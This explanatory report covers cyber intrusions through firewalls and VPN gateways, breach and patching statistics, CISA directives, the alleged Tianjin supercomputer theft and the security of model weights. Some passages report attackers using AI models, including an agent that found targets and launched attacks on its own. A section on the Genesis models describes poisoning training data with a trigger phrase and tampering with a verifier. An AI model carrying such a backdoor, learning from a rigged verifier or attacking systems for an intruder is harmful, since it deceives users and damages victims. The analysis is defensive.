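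The attacker then stole credentials for Active Directory. It also tried common passwords, attempted to create hidden accounts and tried to obtain the keys used to sign SAML login messages, which would let an intruder forge proof of a successful login. Dream could not determine whether any of these further attempts succeeded, so the full extent of the breach is unknown.

To attack on 23 October, the intruder had to adapt the PHP exploit to nine versions of Palo Alto's software. Dream thought this had involved decrypting the software and testing in a laboratory. The intruder either did this within two days of the disclosure or already knew about the flaws. Amazon detected attempts to exploit them on 17 October, so somebody knew about them before the disclosure.

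By 29 October, Palo Alto was urging customers to install patches. The published accounts do not give the date of the first patch, so it is unclear whether the victims could have updated in time. The attack went through the management interface, the pages where administrators change a firewall's settings. The victims could have blocked access to those pages from the internet.

#### What Palo Alto confirmed

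Dream did not name the manufacturer at first. Palo Alto's research team, Unit 42, confirmed Dream's findings on 29 October and said the company had contacted every affected customer. About 0.02% of Palo Alto's installed devices had management interfaces open to the internet and were affected.

The evidence for a link to China is weaker, and Dream has not named a group. Dream based the link on the language of the attacker's prompts, timestamps, the choice of countries and the use of Chinese services, including FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Anyone can use those services, write prompts in another language or fake a timestamp. The choice of countries is better evidence, since a criminal would have little reason to ignore vulnerable firewalls in Europe, but it does not identify a government.

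The choice of flaws does not settle the question either. Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (2026) reports that Beaumont knew of a ransomware group that was using PHP2Shell to break into Palo Alto firewalls.

### Research institutes and the unnamed victims

As of early November 2026, published reports on the four campaigns had named very few victims, none of them research institutes. Mandiant's "education" category may include universities with research networks, but it could equally refer to schools.

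It is too early to conclude that research institutes escaped these attacks. The public learned of the break-in at JAXA about five months after it reportedly began, and MITRE announced its own break-in after three and a half months. By early November 2026, just over four months had passed since the first known SonicWall attack and two months since the first known attacks on NetScaler. Some victims may not yet know that their networks were breached.

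Attackers also continued to use the route taken at MITRE. CrowdStrike reported that Warp Panda, a Chinese espionage group, typically enters through edge devices, moves to VMware's management software and installs BRICKSTORM, the backdoor found in NERVE. In an intrusion early in 2026, the group also exploited a VMware flaw that greatly reduced the record of its activity. The manufacturer fixed the flaw in July. CrowdStrike's account covered American organisations in several sectors, especially law firms, and did not mention research institutes.

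### Language models in the attackers' tools

Two of the four investigations found signs that attackers had used large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Volexity concluded with medium confidence that the Ivanti intruder had used them to build its tools. This judgement is stronger than Volexity's judgement about the intruder's motive, but it is still an inference, because Volexity worked from the memory of a compromised gateway, which could contain the finished tools but not normally a record of how someone wrote them.

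Dream had more direct evidence because it recovered material from the attacker's side. It found an installation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and hacking tools configured to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, according to Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network*. It also found about 40 scripts for use after a break-in. These findings suggest that the attacker had language models available during the operation, but do not establish which scripts a model wrote or whether one helped adapt the PHP exploit. Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems* called AI's exact role unclear.

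Dream also used AI to reconstruct the attack, with an in-house system called Hero. Such a system can misread logs, so outside checks are valuable. Unit 42's reported confirmation covers the compromised firewalls but not the attacker's AI tools.

Investigators have described the use of AI in more detail in other campaigns, though these did not specifically target edge devices. Cisco Talos found that a group attacking web servers, including some in government and education, used AI-generated instructions and exploit scripts in real intrusions. The group got in through publicly known flaws. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), a report from the security firm Hunt.io, describes a campaign in Asia that used commercial AI models as working parts of the operation.

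Unit 42 investigated an attacker who sent instructions through Telegram to a DeepSeek model, which then searched for vulnerable targets, obtained exploits and launched attacks without human intervention. But in the intrusions with a confirmed effect, the attacker carried out the exploitation manually.

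## How often appliances are the way in, and how fast agencies patch them

Broad surveys of break-ins suggest that software flaws have become the most common way in, but most of those flaws seem to be in software other than that on edge devices. The surveys therefore do not support treating appliances as the usual way into a research network, even though the break-ins at JAXA, the Dutch defence ministry and MITRE all began at an edge device. Most organisations patch slowly, though US federal agencies are probably quicker than most.

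### How break-ins begin

The largest recent survey is the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* by Verizon, an American telecoms company. Verizon compiles it from cases supplied by almost 100 contributors, including incident-response firms, law enforcement agencies and insurers. It covers the year to 31 October 2025 and more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries. Verizon counts a case as a breach only if there is confirmation that an unauthorised person obtained data. This excludes intrusions like the one at CISA in January 2024, where investigators found no sign of copying.

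In 31% of the breaches, attackers got in by exploiting a flaw, up from 20% a year earlier. The 31% is a share of about 20,000 breaches, excluding those that staff caused by mistake or by misusing their own access. Phishing was the way in for 16% and stolen credentials for 13%.

Stolen credentials were the most common way in the previous year, at 22%, but they fell partly because Verizon now has a separate category for pretexting, in which the attacker talks a victim into helping during a live conversation. Without that category, credentials would have stood at 16%. They were also used at some stage in 39% of breaches, because intruders who get in through a flaw often need a password to go further.

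Mandiant's latest annual report covers only the firm's own investigations in 2025, but its result is almost the same. Kutscher puts exploits at 32% of intrusions, the most common way in for the sixth year in a row. SecurityWeek reported that voice phishing, in which the attacker phones a staff member, came second at 11%, and that stolen credentials accounted for 9%.

Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* shows a different pattern. Intruders used a valid account with no second login factor in 43.9% of incidents and exploited a flaw in 24.6%. This is probably due as much to differences in the firms' clients as to how attackers behave.

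### The share that belongs to appliances

None of these percentages covers appliances alone. The three flaws that Mandiant saw intruders exploit most often in 2025 were in products other than edge devices, namely SAP and Oracle business software and Microsoft SharePoint, which organisations use to store and share documents.

Verizon's closest figure for appliances is for network devices, a category that includes firewalls and routers. These were involved in 5% of breaches, up from 1.5% a year earlier. Verizon had recently added remote-access devices to the category and recalculated the earlier figure to include them. Even if all of these breaches began with an exploited flaw, they would make up only about one in six of the breaches that began that way.

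The 2025 edition seems to give appliances a larger role. Edge devices and VPNs were the target in 22% of exploitation cases, up from 3%, according to ASIS International (2025), an association of security professionals. Attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 20% of breaches that year, so edge devices would have been the way in for about 4% of all breaches. That is nearly three times the 1.5% in the equipment count for the same year. The estimates depend heavily on definitions, but all are small.

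The figures rise if they include intruders who log in to a VPN gateway with a stolen password. VPNs were a route of attack in about 16% of the cases in Verizon's category of complex intrusions, most of which involved ransomware. VPN access also made up 44% of the connections that criminals offered for sale to other criminals. Patching would not have stopped buyers from using these accounts, which typically cost around $700 for an ordinary user and around $1,300 for an administrator.

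These surveys mostly describe crime, since about 88% of the complex intrusions had a financial motive. Spies may favour appliances more than criminals do, but neither Verizon nor Mandiant publishes the share of espionage cases that began with an appliance.

### Government, education and research

Exploited flaws were a more common way into public bodies than into organisations generally. They were the entry point in 40% of breaches in public administration and 34% in education, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026). State-linked groups were involved in 35% of the public-administration breaches, compared with close to 15% across all sectors.

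Verizon warns that the government figures come from few contributors. Public bodies also often have to report more kinds of incident than companies do. A single campaign can also affect a sector's figures. In 2025 a criminal gang used a zero-day in Oracle's E-Business Suite against more than 100 organisations, many in education.

Research institutes have no separate category. Depending on its legal form, a laboratory could fall under public administration, education or professional services, which also includes law firms and accountants. Espionage was a motive in 33% of breaches in public administration, 21% in education and 5% in professional services, so no single sector is a good stand-in for research.

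### Research bodies that intruders entered another way

Several well-known intrusions into research bodies did not begin at an appliance. In July 2014 the Canadian government accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of breaking into the National Research Council, the country's main public research organisation. The intruders got in through phishing emails, which faster firewall patching would not have stopped. The council shut down its network and expected to take about a year to build a more secure one.

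In May 2020 several European supercomputing centres, including the one that ran the ARCHER machine in Edinburgh, closed their systems to users after break-ins. The security team of EGI, a federation of research computing centres, reported that attackers were using stolen SSH credentials to move from one centre to the next. SSH is the standard way to log in to a remote machine's command line, and researchers often have accounts at several centres. At some centres the attackers used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. There is no public proof that a state was involved, but a spy could have used the same logins to read researchers' files.

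The SharePoint attacks of July 2025 are closer to the appliance cases. The US Energy Department said attackers had begun exploiting a zero-day in its SharePoint servers on 18 July, and that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, was among those affected. Attackers also tried to break into SharePoint servers at Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago. The department said the impact was minimal, partly because it mostly used Microsoft's cloud version, which did not have the flaw.

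The survey figures suggest that SharePoint servers exposed to the internet are a danger, as are exposed appliances such as VPN gateways. An institute that replaced its VPN gateway but left an old document server open to the internet would still give attackers an obvious way in.

### Why counting the known cases misleads

Victims choose what to disclose, so counting the publicly known break-ins at research bodies would not show how often attackers get in through appliances. KAERI at first denied its break-in, and the governments that exposed the campaign against vaccine researchers named no victims. Verizon also complains that a "culture of secrecy" leaves it without many details of individual cases.

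Selective disclosure can badly distort a count of intrusions. Suppose intruders enter 20 institutes in a year, ten through appliances and ten through phishing. If six appliance victims and two phishing victims go public, appliances will account for 75% of the eight known cases, although their true share is 50%.

Organizations breached through an appliance may well be more likely to learn of the break-in and disclose it. When a manufacturer announces a zero-day, thousands of owners check their devices at once and journalists ask who was affected, whereas an institute that falls for a phishing email gets no similar prompt to investigate.

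A second bias leads to undercounting, because edge devices keep few logs. Investigators who find an intruder months later may be unable to trace the entry to the gateway, so they record the cause as unknown or blame the stolen account that the intruder used next. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

### How fast owners fix known flaws

Verizon measured patching by using scans of more than 13,000 organisations' networks to look for flaws listed in CISA's KEV catalogue. In 2025 organisations fully fixed 26% of the KEV flaws they had, down from 38% the year before. They fixed some copies of another 58% and none of the remaining 16%.

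The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, counted from when a scan detects the flaw, which may be later than the patch's release. An organisation with 500 vulnerable laptops reaches a full fix only when it updates the last one, so an institute with a single firewall might finish much sooner than the median.

The size of the increase is also a little uncertain. According to ASIS International, the 2025 edition gave 32 days as the median for flaws in edge devices and said owners had fully fixed about 54% of them. The 2026 edition gives 32 days as the earlier median for KEV flaws in general. The two groups may have had the same median, or the 2026 comparison may mix them. If the percentages are comparable, owners fully fixed a larger share of flaws in edge devices (54%) than in other equipment (38%).

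A second dataset tracked each instance of a vulnerability separately. A week after detection, 60% to 70% of instances were still unpatched, a share that had barely changed since 2022. After four weeks, 35% were still unpatched, compared with 27% in 2024. The median instance was therefore patched between one and four weeks after detection.

Verizon thinks the main reason for the decline is the amount of work. The median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to fix in 2025, up from 11. Many were old, and 80% of the flaws that attackers exploited almost every day dated from before 2024.

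### Are public agencies slower?

Verizon's patching figures do not separate public bodies from companies. Tenable (2025) compared how quickly different industries fixed 17 flaws in edge devices and found that some were months behind, which suggests that late patching is not limited to government.

The best evidence on federal agencies comes from Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for security weaknesses. It reported in 2024 that US civilian agencies were considerably more likely than other organisations to meet CISA's deadlines for KEV flaws. This is unsurprising, since the deadlines are compulsory for agencies and advisory for everyone else. But Bitsight scans networks from the outside, so it can miss machines that are reachable only from within.

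CISA's deadlines are short compared with how long fixes usually take. It gave agencies 21 days to fix the FortiGate flaw used in the Dutch break-in, about half the median time to a full fix in 2025.

An agency can also wrongly believe it has patched its devices. In September 2025 CISA ordered agencies to update Cisco firewalls that intruders were attacking. When it examined their reports that November, it found that some devices agencies had marked as patched were running versions still vulnerable to the attacks.

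### What auditors found at laboratories

The US Energy Department's inspector general reviews the security of the department's unclassified systems every year, including those at its national laboratories. The reviews have repeatedly found computers without security updates and software that the manufacturer no longer supported. For security reasons, the inspector general usually withholds site names and details of the weaknesses, so outsiders cannot tell which laboratories were late to install updates, by how long, or whether the machines were firewalls or office computers.

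In July 2013, intruders took personal information on more than 104,000 people from a departmental system that officials had left unpatched for years. In a special review of the break-in, the inspector general criticized unclear lines of responsibility, among other problems. The case is old and the system did not belong to a laboratory, but responsibility is at least as likely to be unclear where a department owns the equipment and a contractor runs it.

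In a rare check on reported patching, South Korea's audit of public research institutes found that 69% of the flaws two institutes had reported as fixed were still open. It is unclear from the public account whether staff had misreported the work or the updates had failed. Either way, the body supervising those institutes would have greatly overestimated how many flaws were fixed if it relied on their reports.

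Neither set of audits supports a comparison with private laboratories, which seldom publish audits at all.

### Why updates wait

Updating a gateway usually means restarting it, which disconnects everyone working remotely. An institute with users in many time zones and overnight experiments may have no convenient time to do this. A second gateway solves most of the problem, because staff can use one while administrators update the other, but the institute has to buy and maintain both.

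Updates can also break things. An administrator who has seen one lock out half the staff will want to test the next, which adds days to the delay. Testing first is sensible when the flaw is minor, but it is dangerous if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

Old equipment is harder to patch because there may be no update for it. In mid-2025, Verizon found between 45,000 and 50,000 unsupported wireless modems whose management pages anyone on the internet could open. It said even well-intentioned owners would struggle to replace them and recommended segmentation in the meantime. A public institute that wants a new firewall may have to wait for the next budget and then run a tender.

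Patching can take longer when an outside company manages the gateway, because the institute may have to ask the company to install the patch, and the contract may allow maintenance only once a month. The institute may also lack a complete list of its devices. In 2021, CISA ordered agencies to find the Pulse Secure gateways that contractors ran for them, which suggests that some agencies did not already know about all of them.

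### The three directives

CISA can issue binding operational directives, which are standing orders to federal civilian agencies. Three of them deal with the problems described here.

Directive 22-01, issued in November 2021, created the KEV catalogue and set a deadline for fixing each flaw in it. Agencies generally had two weeks to fix new flaws, although CISA could allow more or less time. They had to report their progress, but the directive did not penalise those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

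Directive 26-02, from February 2026, deals with edge devices that their manufacturers no longer support. It covers firewalls, routers, switches and load balancers, among others, as ThaiCERT's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace End-of-Support Edge Devices Within 18 Months* (2026) explains. Particle.news' *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace Unsupported Edge Devices* gives four deadlines:

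- three months to list unsupported devices
- 12 months to remove those already past the end of support
- 18 months to replace all the others identified
- 24 months to set up a continuous search for such devices

The directive is in line with *Managing Information as a Strategic Resource*, as SANS points out. In that 2016 policy, the White House budget office told agencies to phase out unsupported systems as quickly as possible. Ten years later, CISA still thought agencies needed a separate order and up to a year and a half to replace their edge devices.

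Directive 26-04, issued on 10 June 2026, revises the patching rules in 22-01 and an older directive on internet-facing systems. CISA (2026) says the aim is to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer work on lower-risk ones. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, the deadline depends on whether the device is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and whether the attack gives partial or total control.

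The four questions have two possible answers each, which gives 16 combinations. Agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days and carry out "forensic triage", an initial check for signs of a break-in, according to Tenable (2026). A flaw like the one attackers exploited in NetScaler in September would seem to meet all four conditions. Agencies can change the deadline by changing one of the answers, for example by taking a device off the internet.

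The forensic check is the most important change for edge devices, because an update alone may leave an intruder inside. The check will be less useful if it relies on the manufacturer's own tools, which intruders have evaded before.

*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the directive's guidance does not address flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them or flaws that have no patch. It adds that agencies may lack the information to judge whether an attack can be automated. According to Rapid7, the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025. An agency that waited for the listing and then took the full three days to patch could leave the flaw open to attackers for eight days after publication.

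### Whether the directives reach contractor-run laboratories

CISA's directives bind agencies rather than laboratories, and contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. Whether a directive covers a laboratory network therefore depends on whose system it is. Directive 22-01 covers federal information systems, including those that third parties host on an agency's behalf, so it can cover a laboratory network that the contractor operates for the department. The department then has to make the contractor comply, normally through the contract.

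The directives do not cover a contractor's own business network, even if the same staff also use systems that are covered. They also exclude national security systems, which have separate rules. A federal research grant does not by itself bring a university under the directives. Laboratories outside the United States can use the KEV catalogue as free guidance.

This arrangement can cause delays because CISA sends an order to the department, which passes it to the office that supervises the laboratory, which then instructs the contractor. Losing a few days along the way may not matter when the deadline is three weeks, but it could use up all of a three-day deadline unless the laboratory follows CISA's announcements itself.

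There is little public evidence of compliance. Agencies report their progress to CISA, but CISA does not regularly publish which agencies or laboratories met each deadline. Bitsight's finding is encouraging for agencies as a whole but does not report separately on laboratories. By early November 2026 agencies should have finished their lists of unsupported devices, but the first deadline for removing those devices was still three months away. Agencies had until 7 December to comply with directive 26-04, so nobody could yet assess its effect.

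### An example: NetScaler in September 2026

By a rough calculation, a short patching deadline can cut the time an appliance is exposed by more than half. The first known attacks on the NetScaler zero-day took place on 3 September 2026, and Citrix disclosed the flaw and released a fix 24 days later, on 27 September. An institute with one vulnerable appliance that attackers could reach throughout would be exposed for 67 days (24 + 43) if it took 43 days to install the fix, but for 27 days (24 + 3) if it took three.

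| What the owner does | Exposure ends | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnects the appliance on the day after the first rumours | 26 September | 23 |
| Installs the fix in three days | 30 September | 27 |
| Installs the fix in 43 days | 9 November | 67 |

Patching in three days instead of 43 cuts the exposure from 67 days to 27, or by about 60%. Of those 27 days, 24 came before a patch was available. An owner who disconnected the appliance at the first warning would still have been exposed for more than three weeks.

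The calculation uses 3 September as the start of the attacks, although they may have begun earlier. It counts the 43 days from the release of the fix, whereas Verizon counts from detection. It also applies a median for all kinds of KEV flaws to a single appliance, which an alert administrator might have updated within a week.

The risk from each day of exposure also varied. Before 27 September, a small number of suspected state groups were choosing their targets. Afterwards, many attackers were trying every appliance they could find. An institute that the state groups had not targeted faced most of the danger after the disclosure, and could have avoided much of it by patching within three days. An institute they had targeted could have lost its data before Citrix announced anything.

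In that case the patch date matters less than the date when someone finds the intruder. Kutscher reports that intruders in espionage cases went unnoticed for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days across all of Mandiant's cases. An intruder who entered on 3 September and stayed hidden for 122 days would still be there on 3 January 2027, whether the institute patched in September or November.

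## The supercomputing centres at Tianjin and Los Alamos

In February 2026 an anonymous seller offered more than 10 petabytes of data, supposedly from China's National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin. That is about as much as 10,000 good laptops can hold. The seller later claimed to have entered through the centre's VPN and copied files for about six months. Outsiders have been able to check only a very small part of this account.

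The Tianjin centre could hold model weights, since it serves thousands of organisations and supports PyTorch and TensorFlow, two common programs for training AI models. Los Alamos National Laboratory, in the United States, keeps weights from the AI company OpenAI on a supercomputer, but on a classified network. The US Energy Department, which owns the laboratory, is also preparing models whose weights anyone will be able to download.

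### What the Tianjin samples support

The first offer appeared on 4 February on a version of the criminal marketplace BreachForums, according to the security firm SpyCloud's *February Cybercrime Update* (2026). Two days later, an account named FlamingChina posted samples on the messaging service Telegram, Yee reported for CNN in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers*. SpyCloud thinks the same person is behind both accounts.

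The samples came to a few gigabytes. Marc Hofer, who runs a security blog, examined some of them for NetAskari's *China's massive data leak of military secrets* and judged them genuine. He found radar data, physics simulations and a 2025 test report, marked secret for ten years, on a bunker-busting weapon. SpyCloud found files on stealth aircraft and a manual for a system called HPC1, apparently the centre's computing cluster. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security firm SentinelOne, told Yee that the files were what he would expect from such a centre.

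These experts were judging files that the seller had chosen. A genuine report could have come from the computer of one of the centre's clients, and any client might have the manual. The variety of the files makes a single client a less likely source, though a few stolen accounts might have been enough to collect them. The samples also included screenshots of internal directories and user credentials, which are better evidence that someone got into the centre's own systems.

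| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The files are genuine | Several experts' reviews of the samples |
| Someone had access to the centre's systems | Screenshots of directories and credentials, and an apparent remote-desktop session |
| The intruder entered through the VPN | The seller's word |
| The theft exceeded 10 petabytes | The seller's word and screenshots of a storage system |
| The copying took about six months | The seller's word |
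| The intruder still had access in late March | The seller's word |

Reports of the asking price varied widely. SpyCloud saw the full dataset offered for 10 units of the cryptocurrency Monero, which it valued at about $320. That was closer to the price of a single unit, so the total was probably around $3,000. Hofer saw a price of $3,000 just to view the list of contents, and Yee reported hundreds of thousands of dollars for everything. Fliegerfaust's *Tianjin supercomputer breach* (2026) points out that criminals often sell in stages, so the lower prices may have been for a sample of the data. But a seller who really had China's weapons research, and hoped to interest foreign governments, is unlikely to have sold all of it for a few thousand dollars.

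By 10 April the centre had published no notice of a breach, according to Fliegerfaust, and the newest entry on its notices page was from June 2023. Yee had asked China's science ministry and its internet regulator for comment, but neither had publicly confirmed or denied the theft. There appears to have been no official statement since.

China does publicise some break-ins at its own institutions. Feng (2026) reported in *China rejects US cyber smear* that in August 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, again accused the US National Security Agency of attacking China's National Time Service Center. In that case China had a foreign government to blame. Officials have less reason to publicise an embarrassing theft by an unknown seller, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

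### What the seller said about the VPN

Hofer later contacted someone on Telegram who claimed to be the hacker. According to NetAskari's *NSCC hack*, this person had got in through a "compromised VPN domain controller", which Yee shortened to a compromised VPN domain. The difference matters because a domain controller, the server that runs an organisation's directory and checks its users' passwords, normally sits inside the network, behind the VPN gateway.

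The seller may have meant that the intruder broke into the gateway first and then reached the directory. The intruder could equally have logged in with a stolen password, as attackers did at European supercomputing centres in 2020, and attacked the directory from there. The phrase might also be a loose description by someone who didn't know exactly how the break-in happened. The seller didn't name a manufacturer or a flaw.

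Fliegerfaust found that the centre's website has a VPN login, so the claimed route is possible. But a VPN login is normal for a centre with remote users, and anyone inventing the story could have found it on the site. The Tianjin case therefore can't count as a known attack on an edge device, even if the theft was real.

Other routes are possible. Hofer suspected help from an insider. SpyCloud found pirated engineering software among the files. Such software can carry malware, but SpyCloud saw no obvious malware in it.

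### Could five gigabits a second go unnoticed?

Taking 10 petabytes over six months would mean transferring about 55 terabytes a day, or roughly 5 gigabits per second continuously. At that rate, a 5-gigabyte sample would have left the centre in about eight seconds. The samples are therefore consistent with a theft of 10 petabytes, but equally with one that lasted only a few minutes.

The person Hofer spoke to claimed to have used a botnet, a network of computers under one operator's control, to copy the data piece by piece. Cary told Yee that many small transfers to different machines are less likely to raise an alarm than a large transfer to one place. His point holds for each machine taken separately. With 1,000 machines, each would receive about 5 megabits a second, roughly the rate of a video stream.

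Spreading the transfers does not reduce the total, however. All the data would still have to leave through the centre's internet connections, and an administrator who watched the combined outgoing traffic would see an extra 5 gigabits a second. How much this stood out would depend on the capacity and normal load of those connections, which are not public. It would fill half of a 10-gigabit connection but only a twentieth of a 100-gigabit one.

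The theft can also be compared roughly with the centre's workload. The centre says on its website that it runs more than 20,000 computing tasks a day, according to Fliegerfaust. If users downloaded an average of 2.7 gigabytes of results per task, normal traffic would also be about 55 terabytes a day, and the theft would have doubled it. A detailed simulation can easily produce 2.7 gigabytes of results. But many users leave large results at the centre and analyse them there, which would have made normal traffic smaller and the theft far more noticeable.

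An attentive centre would have had other chances to notice the intruder. Reading 10 petabytes from the storage system, which Hofer thought might be most of the data the centre held, might have slowed the system for other users. An ordinary account should not be able to open thousands of other clients' files, so the intruder would have needed administrator access or a great many passwords.

Hofer's first reaction was that somebody would probably have noticed a constant flow of that size, even at a centre with poor security. Cary found the theft easier to believe, and told Yee that cybersecurity in China had been poor for a long time. Yee cites a database of personal information on up to a billion Chinese citizens, which was open to the public for more than a year before someone tried to sell the contents in 2022. That example makes it believable that a mistake could go unnoticed for a long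 time, but an open database is easier to overlook than months of heavy traffic.

Storing the data would also have been difficult. The malware archivist Vx-underground estimated that 10 petabytes would cost about $43,000 a month to store even at the cheapest rate, according to PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* (2026). The seller said the botnet also stored the data, so there was no rent to pay. But if each machine had 100 gigabytes free, the botnet would need 100,000 machines, and more if it kept extra copies. Hofer saw screenshots of a storage system of about the right size but did not regard them as proof.

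On or shortly before 25 March, seven weeks after the first public offer, the seller also claimed that the botnet still had access to the centre and could therefore replace damaged files by downloading them again. If this was true, the centre had failed to shut out an intruder who was openly advertising its data.

The public evidence best fits a real theft of much less than 10 petabytes. That would explain the genuine files and the screenshots without requiring six months of heavy traffic. A smaller theft could still be serious for a centre that holds model weights, since even a very large model takes up only a tiny fraction of 10 petabytes. The published reviews of the Tianjin samples do not mention any weights.

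### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

On 30 January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced an agreement to install OpenAI's o-series models on Venado, its newest supercomputer. The o-series are reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Venado opened in 2024 and spent its first year on research in fields such as materials science and the treatment of disease.

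Los Alamos National Laboratory reports that it then moved Venado to a classified network, and that by 28 August 2025 the machine was running o3, one of the o-series models. Los Alamos shares the machine with two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, and researchers use it for work such as studying how plutonium ages. The NNSA, which oversees all three laboratories, published nearly the same announcement but referred only to "o-series" models (NNSA, 2025).

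According to some accounts, the weights were delivered by hand. The laboratory did not explain in its announcements how they reached Venado, so this remains unconfirmed. Hand delivery would make sense, since a classified network normally has no direct internet connection over which OpenAI could send a file.

This separation blocks the usual first step in attacks on edge devices. The group behind the FortiGate campaign found its victims by scanning the internet, but such a scan should not find a gateway on a classified network. Stealing a scientist's VPN password would not help either, because the scientist cannot log in to Venado from outside the classified network.

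Some of Venado's users are at Livermore in California, hundreds of miles from Los Alamos in New Mexico, so they must connect over a long-distance link. The link needs its own routers and encryption equipment, which can have flaws like any other devices. Someone who got onto the classified network at one laboratory might be able to reach the machine at another. CISA's patching deadlines don't cover national security systems, which probably include this network, so the public has even less information about updates there than at other laboratories.

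Administrators must also bring security updates, new software and any newer models across the barrier, and an attacker could hide malicious code in any of these deliveries. Getting the weights out is harder, because the malware would still need a route back to the attacker. An insider with the right access could copy the weights to a drive and carry it out. The barrier makes insider theft more important relative to other kinds, because it removes the easier ways in from outside.

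The network protects only its own copy of o3. OpenAI kept the original and was selling access to the model from commercial data centres that customers reach over the internet. A spy who wanted the o3 weights could therefore have tried at least one other place, and chosen whichever was easier. If the laboratories trained the model further on classified data, that version might exist only at Los Alamos and could reveal something about the data. The announcements don't mention any such training.

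Separation also limits who can use a machine for research. When Venado moved to the classified network, researchers without access to that network could no longer use it, whereas the Tianjin centre can serve universities, aircraft makers and the armed forces from the same site. In August 2025 Los Alamos was planning another AI supercomputer, for basic research, in 2026. Its users would be more like Tianjin's, and many would probably expect to work remotely. If the laboratory put a company's closed weights on that machine, the machine would need some of the protection that Venado gets from its network.

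### Genesis models and the risk of tampering

The Energy Department has chosen a different arrangement for some of its own models. In August 2026, it announced a programme of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). The programme is part of the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up science with AI that began with an executive order in November 2025. The first model, Genesis-Science-1, comes from a partnership with the American company Arcee AI.

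Stealing the weights before the department publishes them would mainly give a thief a head start, since anyone can get them after that without breaking in. The theft would be more serious if the developers later decided that the stolen version was too dangerous to release, or if it was an early version that lacked safeguards they meant to add.

Some of the material around the models will still have to stay private. The programme asks outside scientists for held-out evaluations, which are tests that the developers keep out of the training data (U.S. Department of Energy). A thief could train a rival model on the answers and make it look better than it is. Contributors can also set conditions on how the developers handle their data, and a theft would break those conditions even though the finished model is public.

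Tampering is a greater danger than theft here. An intruder who reached the training network could add documents that cause the model to give a wrong answer whenever a question contains a certain phrase. Ordinary tests would probably not contain the phrase, so the model could pass them all. The intruder could also alter a verifier, a program that checks the model's answers during training. A faulty verifier might reward simulations that break the laws of physics, and the model would learn to produce more of them.

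None of the intruders in the cases from KAERI to MITRE is known to have altered research data. Several rewrote login software, upgrade scripts and start-up files on the systems they entered, so they had the skill to change files without being caught for some time. They seem to have aimed to copy information, and tampering with a scientific model would serve a different purpose, such as sabotage.

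A saboteur may not need to break in, because the programme invites contributions from outside. Universities, companies and other organisations can apply to supply training data, software and complete base models, which are general-purpose models that developers adapt. A contributor might be malicious, or might pass on files that an intruder had altered on the contributor's less protected network. Contributed software is a particular risk because the developers have to run it.

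The department has some safeguards. Applicants send only a description at first. Reviewers then consider scientific fit, rights and handling, the readiness of experts and evaluations, and technical integration before making a final selection. None of these stages is specifically a security check, although technical integration may include one. Base models must also have "transparent provenance", which should help exclude files of unknown origin.

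In the first round, applications to supply data for early training closed on 14 August and successful applicants had to deliver by 28 August, which left two weeks for both selection and delivery. The gap was 20 days for data and software used later in training. Reviewers can check a dataset's origin in that time, but they would struggle to find a few harmful documents among millions. The department expects further deadlines every three months.

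The training may be spread over several networks. Arcee develops models from start to finish, and the programme has invited other companies to offer computing capacity. Each company will have its own remote-access equipment, and an intruder needs only one weak point to change the data or the model.

Developers can digitally sign the finished file so that users can check that nobody has changed it since. They have to keep the signing key off the network, because an intruder who stole it could sign an altered model. A signature does not help if the tampering happened before signing, since the developers would then be signing a compromised model. If somebody discovered the problem after publication, the department could release a corrected version but could not withdraw the copies that people had already downloaded.

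## From a breached gateway to a copy of the weights

No public account describes an intruder who broke in through an edge device and copied model weights. But intruders have carried out most of the necessary steps on other networks, so we can work out what else would have to go wrong after a gateway was breached.

Suppose a public institute trains a large model on its own cluster of servers with AI chips, and its researchers log in through a VPN gateway. An intruder who controls the gateway still needs working credentials, enough privileges to reach the model, a route to the cluster or its storage, weights in a readable form, and a way to copy them out.

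### What the intruder still needs

Intruders often get credentials from the gateway. They recorded passwords on Pulse Secure gateways as staff logged in, and at MITRE they bypassed the second login factor by taking over open sessions. An institute can limit the damage by asking for the second factor again at the cluster, since a stolen VPN session would then not be enough by itself. The American research organisation RAND recommends physical security keys for sensitive access in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

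An ordinary account may give access only to its owner's project, so the intruder will probably look for an administrator's account. At MITRE, one administrator account was enough to take over the software that ran the virtual machines. Requiring a second person's approval makes a single stolen account less useful. The AI company Anthropic requires employees who need access to model weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get someone else's permission, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The permission expires after a limited time. The approval rule also has to cover administrators of the virtual-machine software, who could otherwise copy the disks without asking.

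The intruder then needs a route to the model's weights. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides an AI data centre into an access zone, where users connect, and separate zones for management, computing and storage. A VPN gateway belongs in the access zone. The weights are in the storage zone and, while the model is running, also in the memory of the computing zone.

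Segmentation should prevent someone in the access zone from reaching either directly. It may have kept the intruders at MITRE from leaving NERVE, but it hindered them much less inside that network.

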